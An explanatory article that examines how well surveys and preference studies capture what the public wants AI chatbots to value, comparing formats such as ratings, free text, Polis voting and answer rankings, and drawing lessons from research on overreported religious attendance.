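# How Reliable Are Surveys of What People Want AI Systems to Value?

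## What do these surveys ask, and what would a wrong answer be?

In surveys of AI values, members of the public describe how they want AI systems to behave, through polls, questionnaires or rating exercises. Many concern chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of it. A respondent might say whether a chatbot should give opinions on politics, how much its accuracy matters, or which of four replies to an awkward question is best. Universities, polling firms and the companies that build the systems all run such surveys.

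*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field using a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies. It gives several reasons for surveying the public. Answers help explain how people behave towards AI, reveal effects on society that are otherwise hard to measure, and give the people affected by the technology some say in it. They can also guide developers in shaping how a model behaves. Accuracy matters more for this last use, because if a company changes its rules in response to a survey, a mistake in the answers can end up in the product.

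### Five ways of asking

The most familiar format is the agree-or-disagree poll. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) asked how far respondents agreed that an AI system that generates false and harmful political content "should be treated as an autonomous speaker under freedom of speech principles", as opposed to a tool that humans use. Pollsters also use fixed lists, as when Anthropic (2026) asked nearly 52,000 Americans to pick their top three hopes for AI from 17 options. These formats are quick and easy to count, but the pollster chooses the words and the options, and a respondent whose real hope isn't listed has to pick something else.

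In importance ratings, people rate named values one at a time. The main example is PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,500 people stated what they wanted from AI and then rated AI responses. One of its eight importance items was "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses" (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). Respondents moved a slider between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree", and the software recorded its position as a number from 0 to 100, which it hid so that people would not anchor later answers on earlier ones. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a later analysis of the same data, calls these ratings "stated priorities". But respondents could give all eight items the highest rating, so the ratings record how much someone approves of each value and are a weaker guide to which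 one that person would give up for another.

The same people also wrote free-text instructions to an AI. The question began "Imagine you are instructing an AI language model how to behave" and asked them to describe the traits it should always show, the behaviour they did not want to see, and any changes for different settings, such as professional help or storytelling. This format lets respondents raise values that no researcher thought to list, but their answers are usually short. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), which analyses these texts, reports an average of 40 words and treats them as "top of mind" preferences, which recent news or a recent experience with a chatbot may well have influenced.

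In another format, people vote on statements, some of them written by other participants. Anthropic (2023) invited about 1,000 American adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" They used Polis, an online platform where each person votes "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure" on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The researchers supplied 21 opening statements as examples, and participants could add their own after casting 30 votes. Participants contributed 1,127 statements, and 275 remained in the pool after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and off-topic statements. The researchers rejected as off-topic a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no means of doing so.

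Finally, people can rank AI responses without naming any value. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study that used this format with about 1,000 people. One prompt, reproduced in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), was "would universal basic income help the us economy?" Participants ranked four candidate answers from best to worst. A language model had written the candidates to represent different views of what a good answer would be. Participants also scored written criteria, such as that the answer should give arguments on both sides, from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this). The rankings show which answer people preferred, and the criteria are an attempt to find out why.

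### How the answers reach AI systems

One route is through a company's written rules. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as a target that the company trains its models towards and evaluates them against. Anthropic's counterpart is a constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that this document plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes how Claude behaves.

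Huang and colleagues turned votes into such a document almost mechanically. Software sorted the voters into two opinion groups, A and B, according to how they had voted. Each statement *s* then received a score for what the researchers call group-aware consensus:

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | A, *s*) × P(agree | B, *s*)

The two terms are the estimated chances that a random member of each group agrees with the statement. Because the formula multiplies them, a statement needs support from both groups to score well. If 95% of A and 40% of B agree, it scores only 0.38, however big A is. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution, which put the cut-off at 0.723. A statement with 90% agreement in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72 and just miss. After merging similar statements, the researchers had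 75 principles, and they trained an experimental model to follow them.

OpenAI's route left more to the company's judgement. Its researchers had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, looked for places where the participants disagreed, and turned the disagreements into proposed amendments. After internal review, OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and set others aside. In *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) point out that attitude surveys are on the fourth of eight rungs, "consultation", on a well-known ladder of citizen participation. They consider this a legitimate step but not sufficient by itself.

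The other route uses preference data, meaning human ratings or comparisons of AI responses, instead of written rules. Developers collect this data and use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. People compare pairs of responses and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements. Developers then adjust the language model so that its responses get high predicted scores. The datasets can be so large that nobody goes back to ask what a particular rater meant; the one that accompanies *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* contains 233,319 comparisons by people in five countries.

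### What an answer might mean

Reliability, in the technical sense, is whether the same person gives the same answer when asked again. Validity is whether the answer measures what researchers take it to measure. An example from Ghafouri and colleagues shows how answers can be reliable without being valid. Suppose one rater always understands "helpful" as "informative" and another always understands it as "emotionally supportive". Each may give the same scores week after week, so their answers are reliable, but averaging them would be a mistake because the two raters are scoring different things. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that validity therefore has to come first, and that the field has worked hard on combining people's judgements without checking often enough that the judgements are preferences at all.

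A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked, and a revealed preference is what their choices or ratings suggest they want. Economists use the second term more strictly, for what they can infer from choices under certain assumptions, so Kirk and colleagues prefer to call PRISM's response ratings "contextual" preferences. The looser sense is convenient here, but rating a chatbot's reply in a paid study is a rather weak kind of choice because the rater does not have to live with the result.

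People can also sincerely want one thing for themselves and another for society. Someone might like a blunt chatbot for her own use and a gentle one for teenagers in distress. Some surveys ask about the two separately. Anthropic asked how much AI involvement people would prefer in their own jobs, and asked separately how heavily the government should be involved in areas such as privacy and child safety. In OpenAI's study, participants ranked the answers once by their own preferences and again by what they thought best for the world. The PRISM item about factual responses doesn't distinguish between them, so "important" could mean important to the respondent or to everyone who uses the system. Even a careful ranking may miss effects that appear only at scale. OpenAI gives the example of targeted political persuasion, which a participant judging a single reply has little reason to think about.

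Two sources of error matter especially for questions about values. Social desirability bias is the shift in answers towards what respondents think others approve of. Identity expression is answering a question as if it asked what kind of person one is, and it can happen even when nobody is watching. For example, a man alone at his laptop who rates honesty 98 out of 100 may be thinking more about his own honesty than a chatbot's. Either error would raise the score, so a researcher cannot tell from the score alone which one occurred, or whether either did.

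### What could an answer be checked against?

If a survey asks people whether they went to church last Sunday, a researcher with a good enough record could check their answers against what they did. A question about the AI someone wants doesn't refer to an event that could be checked this way, so a "wrong" answer has to mean something else. A researcher might compare the answer with four other things, and not all of these comparisons test for the same fault.

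The simplest check on an answer is to ask the same person again later. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania put several questions about AI to 1,241 Americans in spring 2026 and again that summer. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives the correlation between the two sets of answers for four of the questions. The correlation is 1 when everyone keeps exactly the same position relative to everyone else. Following individuals matters because a national average can stay the same even when half the people change their answers. If answers to a question change more or less at random, many of them are probably nonattitudes, answers made up on the spot by people who had no opinion beforehand. But people may also have changed their minds, particularly after months of news about AI. A steady answer is weak evidence of honesty, because a respondent can exaggerate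 by the same amount both times.

Comparing people's ratings with their choices is a more demanding test. If people who rate accuracy highly also tend to pick the more accurate of two replies, their ratings help predict what they will reward. But when all the replies are equally accurate, even someone who cares only about accuracy has no way to show it. Raters may also respond to something unrelated to the value being tested, such as length, which is why Kirk and colleagues instructed the models in PRISM to keep their replies to 50 words or fewer. The RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on this kind of training, cites the economist Amartya Sen's 1973 argument that choice is not the same as preference, and Albert Hirschman's point that people have preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone who enjoys flattery may wish that they didn't. So when a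 person's survey answer and choice differ, it takes a further argument to decide which one is the mistake.

Researchers can also try to find out what people would say after thinking an issue over. Deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, is a formal way to do this. As *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes it, a random sample of citizens answers a poll, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts, and then answers the poll again. Meta, the company behind Facebook, held such a forum on chatbots in 2023. Hewitt and colleagues find the method attractive because people who disagree about how opinion ought to change can still agree that the procedure for changing it was fair. By this standard, an answer is wrong if the person who gave it would abandon it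 after learning more. The method cannot show what the rest of the public thinks now, since most people have not gone through this process. The result may also depend on who wrote the briefing material, and participants may be influenced by wanting their group's approval.

Indirect questioning estimates a group's views without any respondent openly stating the sensitive answer. In a list experiment, people report how many items on a list they agree with, but not which ones. Suppose that a random half of a sample sees three harmless statements and the other half sees the same three plus "I would like a chatbot to flatter me". If the average counts are 1.6 and 2.0, the difference suggests that about 40% agree with the extra item, provided that adding it did not change how people answered the other three. If only 15% agree when asked directly, reluctance to admit it is a likely reason. The estimate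 applies to the group, so the researcher never learns which respondents held back. Secrecy also does little to reduce identity expression, because someone who answers in order to be a certain kind of person can do so in private too.

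## What do people say they want AI systems to value?

Most people who answer these surveys want AI systems to be accurate, useful and safe. They disagree more about whether a system should share their values, sound like a person or refuse risky requests. The measured level of disagreement depends a good deal on how the questions are asked, and it tends to be lowest in surveys that let people approve of everything.

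### Rating values one at a time

PRISM has the most detailed ratings. Kirk and colleagues collected them between 22 November and 22 December 2023 from English speakers on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In the UK and the US, they recruited samples that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere they ran 33 smaller national studies, with quotas to stop the countries with the most Prolific workers from dominating. The participants were born in 75 countries, but *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, which analyses 1,396 of the 1,500, counts only 35 countries of residence. After giving their importance ratings, participants each held about six conversations with language models from a pool of 21, and the whole task took 70 minutes on average. The models' replies in the study therefore could not have influenced the ratings, although 84% of participants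 had already used a language model in some form.

These are the average ratings from the 1,396 people, on the 0-to-100 scale. The standard deviation shows how widely their ratings varied around the average.

| It is important that an AI language model is, or offers | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 89.6 | 14.3 |
| Factuality | 88.7 | 16.2 |
| Fluency | 86.8 | 16.2 |
| Safety | 80.5 | 25.1 |
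| Diversity of viewpoints | 76.0 | 19.8 |
| Creativity | 69.8 | 22.2 |
| Reflects my values | 54.2 | 26.3 |

Almost everyone rated the first three highly. Safety also has a high average, but its ratings vary much more. Because ratings could not go above 100, that much variation means a fair number of people rated safety far below the average. Ratings for "reflects my values" formed roughly a bell curve around the middle of the scale. Many participants did not think it especially important for a model to reflect their values, which complicates the idea of matching AI to people's values. Some may have taken the item to mean a chatbot that sides with them, and it is reasonable not to want that.

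*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) found a similar order in two national surveys of 1,800 people in Germany and 1,756 in the United States, conducted in March 2024. Both samples came from online panels, with quotas for characteristics such as age and gender. Respondents rated how important four criteria were to them "when choosing AI-enabled services", from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important).

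| Criterion | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable results | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Measures against illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Efforts to find and reduce bias | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Encouraging positive social values | 4.55 | 4.43 |

Converted from the seven-point scale to a scale of 0 to 100, the American averages are about 84 for accuracy and about 59 for encouraging social values. These are fairly close to PRISM's figures for factuality and for reflecting one's values. In both countries, respondents gave the least support to having an AI system promote a view of how society ought to be. Germans rated safety slightly above accuracy.

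Americans rated the first three criteria higher than Germans did, even after the researchers allowed for differences in age, education, politics and use of AI. The difference on the fourth criterion was not statistically significant, so Americans don't seem to rate everything higher. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people demand more of AI in a country where it is already part of daily life. The two countries' respondents also came from different panel companies, which could explain some of the gap. Ratings varied within each country too, with supporters of the Democrats and of the German Greens, for instance, tending to rate all four criteria higher.

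### What people ask for in their own words

PRISM's participants look much less alike in the instructions they wrote to an imaginary AI. For *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, a researcher read all 1,500 texts and recorded which of about 50 values each person asked for, rejected or had mixed feelings about. Most of the values came from an existing framework for studying human values, with additions such as human-likeness. 729 people (49%) asked for truthfulness, and no other value reached a quarter. Warmth and helpfulness came to 23%, usefulness and politeness to 22% each, and protection from danger to 21%.

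The same group of people gave safety an average of 80.5 out of 100 when a survey item named it, but only about a fifth of them brought up anything like it on their own. The other four fifths may still care about it, since people writing a few sentences leave out what they take for granted. Annoyance with chatbots that made things up may partly explain why so many asked for truth. The question also mentioned different settings, which may have prompted some of the 12% who asked for customisation.

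Most people who wanted truthfulness just used a word such as "factual" or "accurate". The rest were more specific but wanted different things. Some wanted the AI to present every side and let the user decide. Others wanted it to rely on reputable sources or expert consensus, and a smaller group mentioned science, peer review or fact-checking. Many wanted it to admit when it was unsure. Some wanted knowledge even if it was "unpopular", and saw political correctness or censorship as the main threat to it. If a user asked whether fluoride in drinking water is dangerous, a system that follows expert consensus would answer differently from one that gives all sides equal room, and each would satisfy some of the 729 people.

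Requests for an unbiased AI have the same problem. Eighteen per cent of participants did not want the AI to be biased or to influence users' opinions, but some were worried about a "white male eurocentric viewpoint" and others about a "woke/liberal" one.

People openly disagreed on two subjects, human-likeness and guardrails (limits on what a model will say or help with). Of the 229 who mentioned human-likeness, 57% wanted it, 33% rejected it and 10% had mixed feelings. One participant asked the AI to "create the illusion that it can empathize", while another called human-like AI "very creepy". Of the 162 who mentioned guardrails, 65% were in favour, 23% were against and 11% had mixed feelings. Some of those with mixed feelings had run into the limits themselves, for example when a system flagged their fiction. These splits come from small groups, though. Only 38 of the 1,500 people explicitly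 rejected guardrails, and the texts don't show what those who never mentioned them would have said.

All these percentages depend on a reader's judgement about what each text was asking for. To test that judgement, a second person coded 10% of the texts independently. The researchers report their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two coders would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

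A kappa of 0 means that the coders did no better than chance, and 1 means that they always agreed. Their average across the values was 0.49, which the researchers call moderate. The percentage of judgments on which they agreed could be much higher, because most texts don't mention most values and two coders will often agree that a value is absent. If chance alone produced 80% agreement, a kappa of 0.49 would correspond to about 90%. But the disagreements would then fall largely on the texts that might mention the value.

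Only a great deal of recoding would remove the gap between truthfulness, at 49%, and the other values, all at 23% or less. The order of the values between 21% and 23% means very little. The two coders also differed consistently because they understood a few categories differently, notably the category for warmth and helpfulness and the one for customisation. A language model that coded the same sample agreed with a human coder about as well as the two humans agreed with each other (0.55).

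Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* used open questions on a far larger scale. In December 2025 a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 of the company's users, in 159 countries and 70 languages, and Claude also sorted the answers into categories. Most of the interview was about what people hoped to do with AI, but Claude also asked whether AI could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value". The most common worry was unreliability, such as false statements and invented citations, at 26.7%, followed by jobs and the economy at 22.3%. Another 11.7% worried that AI would be too restricted and 10.8% that it would be too permissive or agreeable, so a company that tried to satisfy one of these groups might well make things worse for the other. Everyone in the study already used Claude, so it would have missed people who had tried Claude and given up because of its mistakes.

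### Choosing between values

In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) made people choose between values, whereas a rating scale would have let them call every value important. The study came out before ChatGPT and concerned systems that make predictions, such as whether a patient has a disease or whether an applicant will repay a loan. After the researchers removed people who had failed more than one attention check, the respondents were 516 people from a sample matched to the US census, 607 crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, and 140 AI practitioners, recruited mostly through Twitter.

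Each person first picked the five most important values from a list of 12, each briefly explained. If people had picked at random, about 42% would have chosen any given value. In the census-matched sample, 76% picked safety, and more than 60% picked each of performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners were less likely than the public to choose safety and performance and more likely to choose fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity. When considering a particular system, they also rated most values as less important than the public did. The practitioners were a small group of volunteers, and 52% of them described themselves as liberal, against 26% of the census-matched sample. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this political difference explains about 27% of the gap over fairness. Even so, the result gives developers a reason not to assume that the public shares their priorities.

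The participants then decided what developers should do when two values conflict. Most put safety ahead of both autonomy and transparency, and privacy ahead of both performance and fairness. The census-matched sample split almost evenly between fairness and performance. Across the three groups, this choice also depended on the system. Participants favoured performance for medical diagnosis and film recommendations, and fairness for bank loans and advertising, a difference that a general score for the importance of fairness would not have shown.

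The Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* was an early exercise of this kind, with OpenAI as an audience. In June 2023, 1,000 Americans ranked statements about what they most wanted to ensure in making AI safe for the public, and they could add their own. The top-ranked statement was about avoiding overreliance on systems that people, including researchers, do not fully understand. Worries about overbearing regulation ranked last. Because the question had already made safety the goal, the rankings could compare different kinds of safety but could not show how much people cared about safety compared with, say, usefulness.

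Some of the largest recent surveys cover AI's place in society more than how a model should behave. In Anthropic's poll of nearly 52,000 Americans, which YouGov ran in late 2025, the most popular hope was curing diseases (48% put it in their top three), followed by helping people with disabilities (36%). When asked what would best ensure that AI serves humanity, respondents most often chose making companies legally liable for harm (47%) and putting safety before growth (44%). Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how the technology is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed. These results suggest that many people would object to a company deciding alone how its chatbot should answer a question about abortion, but the company can't learn from them how it should answer.

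For *AI Usage* (2026), YouGov asked 1,082 US adult citizens in April 2026 about more specific things an AI system might do. Large majorities opposed giving instructions for making weapons (76% to 7%) and recommending how people should vote (73% to 8%). A smaller majority opposed giving definitive medical diagnoses and treatment plans (59% to 18%). Opinion on investment advice was nearly even, with 39% opposed, 34% in favor and about a quarter taking neither side.

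### Judging rules and answers

The remaining studies asked people to vote on rules or compare answers, and they appear to show the strongest agreement. In the 2023 experiment, 1,002 Americans cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each, on rules for Anthropic's chatbot. Huang and colleagues measured how divisive each statement was by subtracting from 1 the gap between the share who agreed and the share who disagreed, so scores range from 0 for unanimity to 1 for an even split. The median was 0.25, the score a statement would get if 80% agreed, 5% disagreed and the rest passed.

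About half of the ideas in the public's final list of principles also appeared in Anthropic's own constitution at the time. The public's version emphasised objectivity and accessibility more, for instance accessibility for people with disabilities, and more of it described good behaviour to encourage instead of bad behaviour to avoid. Under one principle, answers should be "as unbiased and objective as possible, regardless of topic". When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public's principles explained at length why it was real, and the model trained on Anthropic's declined to answer. On political questions, the public's model more often refused to give an opinion. Answering and declining are both defensible readings of "objective", and the people who voted for such statements did not have to say which they meant.

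The final list could hardly have contained much disagreement, because the researchers kept only statements that did well with both groups of voters. Consensus scores in the pool ranged from 0.04 to 0.96. The public also made contested statements about AI, but the method was designed to exclude them.

In a less abstract study in 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four answers to each of between five and 20 prompts. It reported that they agreed with its Model Spec about 80% of the time, though the participants never read the document. OpenAI gave the Model Spec and the same answers to a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, had it rank the answers as the document would require, and compared its ranking with each participant's. The 80% figure therefore measures agreement between these rankings, not the share of people or opinions that supported the Model Spec.

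OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain how it calculated the 80%. One common method is to count pairs. Four answers make six pairs, and two rankings agree on a pair if they put the same answer higher. By that method, 80% would be just under five pairs out of six, while a random ranking would match three on average. The comparison also depends on how the model interprets the Model Spec, which can often be read in more than one way. OpenAI points out that the model had already been trained on human preference data. Its rankings might therefore match the participants' because of that training, regardless of what the Model Spec said, which would raise the agreement rate.

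To compare topics, OpenAI had the same model grade how relevant each conversation was to each part of the Model Spec, and used only the most relevant ones. Average agreement was high overall, and participants agreed strongly with the rules on honesty about uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. They departed from the rules mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. These topics all concern the limits of acceptable speech, the kind of subject that leads people to argue about chatbots.

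Averaging people's rankings can also make them look more united than they are. In a follow-up with 982 people, Hitzig and colleagues scored new answers using the criteria from the first study. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, but the scores matched the average of everyone's rankings for a prompt about 75% of the time.

The criteria often conflicted with each other. One prompt came from an imaginary manager who thought women too emotional for leadership and wanted to avoid hiring them without being sued. Participants gave positive ratings both to stating "a clear moral objection" and to keeping a "neutral, non-judgmental tone". Hitzig and colleagues published a full set of criteria and a short one, which keeps at most four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. The short set for this prompt includes neither of those two. Its criteria are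 that the model should warn about the legal risks, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of women in leadership and not encourage advertising the job only to men. A developer who saw only the short set would not know that participants had also favored two conflicting criteria.

### Where the surveys agree

Accuracy ranks at or near the top in nearly every survey that lists it, and also in open-ended surveys. A list can suggest an answer that respondents would not have thought of, and an open question can miss things they care about but forget to mention, so a value that does well in both probably owes little to either flaw. Safety does well on every list but appears in only about a fifth of PRISM's free-text responses. The evidence that the public broadly wants safety therefore depends more on pollsters having named it than the evidence for accuracy does.

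The high level of agreement is partly a product of the formats. When people rate values separately, they can rate one highly without giving up another, and 37 people in PRISM gave the same rating to all seven attributes in the table. General words also increase agreement, since people who disagree about what truth is can all approve of "factual". Voting systems that select for consensus and summaries that drop conflicting criteria remove much of the remaining disagreement. Disagreement reappears when people have to give up one value for another, as with fairness and performance, or when they judge a particular case, such as a sexual story or an investment tip.

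These are also the cases in which developers most need guidance. Hardly anyone proposes an inaccurate chatbot, so an average of 88.7 for factuality resolves few disagreements about what a model should do. It would help more to know how much accuracy people would give up for a kinder reply, or how often they would accept the refusal of a harmless request in order to stop a harmful one. PRISM's importance scales and the German and American ones did not measure these trade-offs.

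## How far do people overstate their religious attendance, and why?

Researchers can check religious attendance against other evidence, which has made it the best-studied case of misleading self-report. As Lohr (2025) explains in *How Many People Attend Religious Services?*, a poll alone can't reveal exaggeration because it records only how often people say they attend. Researchers have compared these answers with headcounts at services, diaries and mobile phone location data. All three suggest that regular attendance in the United States is lower than Americans say, but they give different estimates of the gap.

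### Counting people in church

In the early 1990s, about 40% of American Protestants and 50% of Catholics told pollsters that they attended church in a given week. The sociologists Kirk Hadaway, Penny Marler and Mark Chaves checked these figures in a 1993 study of Protestants in Ashtabula County, Ohio, and Catholics in 18 dioceses. In the county, they counted people in pews and cars in church car parks and used pastors' attendance reports, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Researchers Challenge Data on Churchgoing*. Hadaway and Marler's *Did You Really Go To Church This Week?*, on Religion Online, reports that 20% of Protestants and 28% of Catholics attended, about half the rates in the polls.

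To turn a headcount into a percentage, a researcher also needs to know how many Protestants or Catholics live in the area, and either number can be wrong. The sociologist Robert Woodberry said that the count left out Eastern Rite Catholics and people who went to Mass at shrines, in hospital chapels or on college campuses (Religion News Service, 1998). He also thought that the researchers had overestimated the Catholic population of Ashtabula County, which they denied. But even his own estimate of national attendance was only about 29%.

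Another explanation for the high poll figures, proposed by Woodberry, is that churchgoers are easier to reach and more willing to answer surveys. If so, a poll could overstate attendance even if every respondent told the truth. Woodberry found that reported attendance was 15 percentage points higher in a poll with a low response rate than in one with a high rate. However, the two polls also differed in sampling method and in whether interviews took place by telephone or in person.

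Later tests have given this explanation little support. Brenner (2018), in *Does Survey Nonresponse Bias Estimates of Religious Service Attendance?*, describes an experiment by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, in which extra effort raised the response rate from 25% to 50%. The share reporting weekly attendance was 37% with ordinary effort and 36% with extra effort. Brenner, a sociologist who has written much of the research on this subject, ran his own test at 3,000 addresses in and around Boston. He sent interviewers back to a random sample of the households that had not responded, offering $20. People who took part this time reported about as much attendance as those who had answered at first. More than half of the follow-up households still didn't take part, though, and their attendance might have been different.

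### Asking about the whole day

A time diary records everything a person did in a day, without telling them which behaviour is being studied. An interviewer might ask what someone did after getting up on Sunday, then what they did next, and so on until bedtime. A person who went to church will normally mention it. Someone who stayed at home would have to make up a visit and fit it between breakfast and lunch, which takes more deliberate invention than saying "every week" when asked how often they go to church.

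*Data Collection Mode and Social Desirability Bias in Self-Reported Religious Attendance* (Presser and Stinson, 1998) found lower attendance in American diaries than in answers to ordinary survey questions. *Overreporting of Church Attendance in the US* (Brenner, 2011) extended the comparison to 14 countries and four decades. American surveys had long given attendance rates of about 35% to 45%, while diaries from the most recent decade gave 24% to 25%. *Pray tell* (2010), a University of Michigan news release about the study, reports an American gap of 10 to 18 percentage points and a similar gap in Canada. Gaps in Europe were smaller. They were largest in Catholic countries, but even in Ireland, where attendance was high, the gap was only about 4 to 8 points.

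The European results also help show that the diaries capture church attendance. If people often forgot to mention church when describing their Sundays, large gaps should have appeared in Europe too.

A Canadian survey from 2005 came close to showing which people exaggerated, which national averages can't do. Interviewers took a diary from each person near the start of a telephone call and asked about religious attendance near the end. *Identity as a Determinant of the Overreporting of Church Attendance in Canada* (Brenner, 2012) analysed 2,816 people whose diaries covered a Sunday, leaving out groups such as Jews and Muslims who traditionally worship on other days. Of these, 551 said they attended at least weekly, but only 242 of them had a religious service in their diary.

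Not all of the other 309 were exaggerating, since some weekly churchgoers would have been ill or away that Sunday, and some Catholics go to Mass on Saturday evening. But even if all 551 had gone only three Sundays out of four, about 413 should have had a service in their diary. Hardly anyone seems to have understated their attendance. Only 84 people had a service in their diary without claiming to go weekly, and most of them said they went at least once a month, so they may well have described their habits correctly.

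### Following phones

Headcounts and diaries usually cover only one day per person, so they can't show how many people attend nearly every week. Pope (2024) estimated this in *Religious Worship Attendance in America* using location data from 2,131,844 American smartphones between April 2019 and February 2020. Each phone had recorded a visit to some known place, such as a home or shop, on at least 325 of 335 days. Pope counted at most one visit a week to a place of worship, and only on that religion's main day of worship, which is Sunday for most churches. "Weekly" attenders had visits in at least 36 of the 47 weeks, which allows for roughly one absence a month.

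| Attendance | What people said in a Pew survey | What the phones recorded |
|---|---|---|
| At least once a year | 46% | 73% |
| At least once a month | 30% | 21% |
| Weekly | 22% | 5% |

The phones recorded more people attending at least once a year, probably because they also picked up choir concerts and the weddings and funerals that Pew told people to leave out. For weekly attendance, the gap is far larger than the gap estimated from headcounts or diaries. When Pope counted visits on any day of the week, the share attending weekly rose to 9%, but he thinks this is too high because it includes parents who drop off children at a church preschool.

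Critics, including the demographer Lyman Stone, objected that phone data would miss many visits. Reception can be poor inside buildings, people turn their phones off, and some religious groups, such as Orthodox Jews, avoid using phones on the sabbath (Deseret News, 2024). Other people leave their phones at home. In *Response from Devin Pope, on religious attendance*, Pope accepted these problems but thought them smaller than Stone did. In an online survey of about 5,000 people that he ran for the paper, 87% of those who attended services said they always or almost always took their phones. He also argued that surveys have serious biases of their own, and that no other existing method could estimate how many people attend frequently. The 87% is itself a self-report, though people have less obvious reason to exaggerate about carrying a phone.

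Missed visits could greatly lower the weekly figure. Suppose a woman attends in 42 of the 47 weeks and her phone records 80% of her visits. The data will contain 33.6 of her visits on average, which is below the threshold of 36. If each visit has the same independent 20% chance of going unrecorded, she has only about a 24% chance of counting as a weekly attender. Among 100 people like her, the data would show about 24 weekly attenders, even though only a fifth of all visits were missed. If instead 20 of the 100 always left their phones at home and the other 80 never did, the data would show 80.

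Scattered missed visits could therefore make a true figure of 22% appear as about 5% in the phone data, which would explain the entire gap. But total attendance suggests that some of the gap comes from people overstating how often they go. If 22% of Americans really went nine weeks out of ten, they alone would bring attendance in a typical week to about 20% of the population. Pope estimates about 14%, which would become 17.5% if the phones missed one visit in five. The American Time Use Survey, a government diary survey, gives 19% for a typical Sunday in 2019. Both totals include occasional attenders, so the share attending nearly every week is probably below 22%, though it could still be well above 5%.

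Pope's checks on the data had mixed results. The phone data, scaled up to the whole population, gave an average crowd of 30,364 at a sample of baseball games, against an actual average of 30,313. The data undercounted attendance at professional basketball games by about 30% and were equally inaccurate for a chain of cinemas, although missing locations in the database could explain about half of that error. The database also held only about 228,000 of an estimated 380,000 places of worship, so Pope adjusted his figures for the missing ones. The National Bureau of Economic Research still listed the study as a working paper in 2026, and in March of that year EconPapers, an index of economics research, described the bureau's version as "currently unavailable", without giving a reason.

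### Impressing an interviewer or expressing an identity

One explanation for overreporting is impression management, or trying to make someone else think well of you. A respondent who says she goes to church every week may want the interviewer's approval. If this is the main cause, people should overreport less when there is no interviewer.

The other explanation is identity expression. The respondent may be sincerely saying that she is a churchgoing person. If so, the exaggeration should continue when people answer in private, and it should be most common among people to whom religion matters a great deal. The distinction matters for surveys of AI values because most of them take place online without an interviewer, so a bias that only an interviewer produces would have little effect on them.

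People seem to claim more religious attendance when they are speaking to an interviewer. In 2013 the Public Religion Research Institute (PRRI) put identical questions to 2,002 Americans by telephone and 2,317 online. PRRI's *Catholics and white mainline Protestants most likely religious groups to exaggerate church attendance* reports that 36% claimed weekly attendance on the telephone and 31% online. The difference was larger in the share who said they seldom or never attended, which was 30% on the telephone and 43% online. Even among people with no religion, 73% said this on the telephone and 91% online.

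These were separate samples, so some of the difference could come from who took part. Pew Research Center's *From Telephone to the Web* describes a better test from 2014, which randomly assigned 3,003 members of one panel to a telephone interview or a web questionnaire. Web respondents were seven points more likely to say that they seldom or never attended services. Most other questions about religion, including whether it was very important to the respondent, gave similar results in both formats. By 2020 the difference in Pew's ordinary surveys was larger, though these again used separate samples. Pew Research Center (2021) found that 43% reported at least monthly attendance by telephone, against 33% in a survey that people filled in themselves online or on paper.

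But people still seem to exaggerate when they answer alone. In PRRI's online survey, 31% claimed to attend weekly, well above the 24% to 25% in American diaries, even though the diary figure also includes occasional churchgoers who happened to attend that Sunday. The diaries are some years older, and American attendance has been falling, so diaries from 2013 would probably have shown a wider gap.

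Survey answers during the pandemic are another hint that people describe what they are usually like. Many congregations had closed or limited their services in summer 2020, but 32% of Pew's online panel reported attending at least monthly, compared with 31% a year earlier. The question asked how often people attend in general, so they could reasonably have thought of normal times. Pew writes that a person who overstates attendance may mean "I'm the kind of person who goes to church every week".

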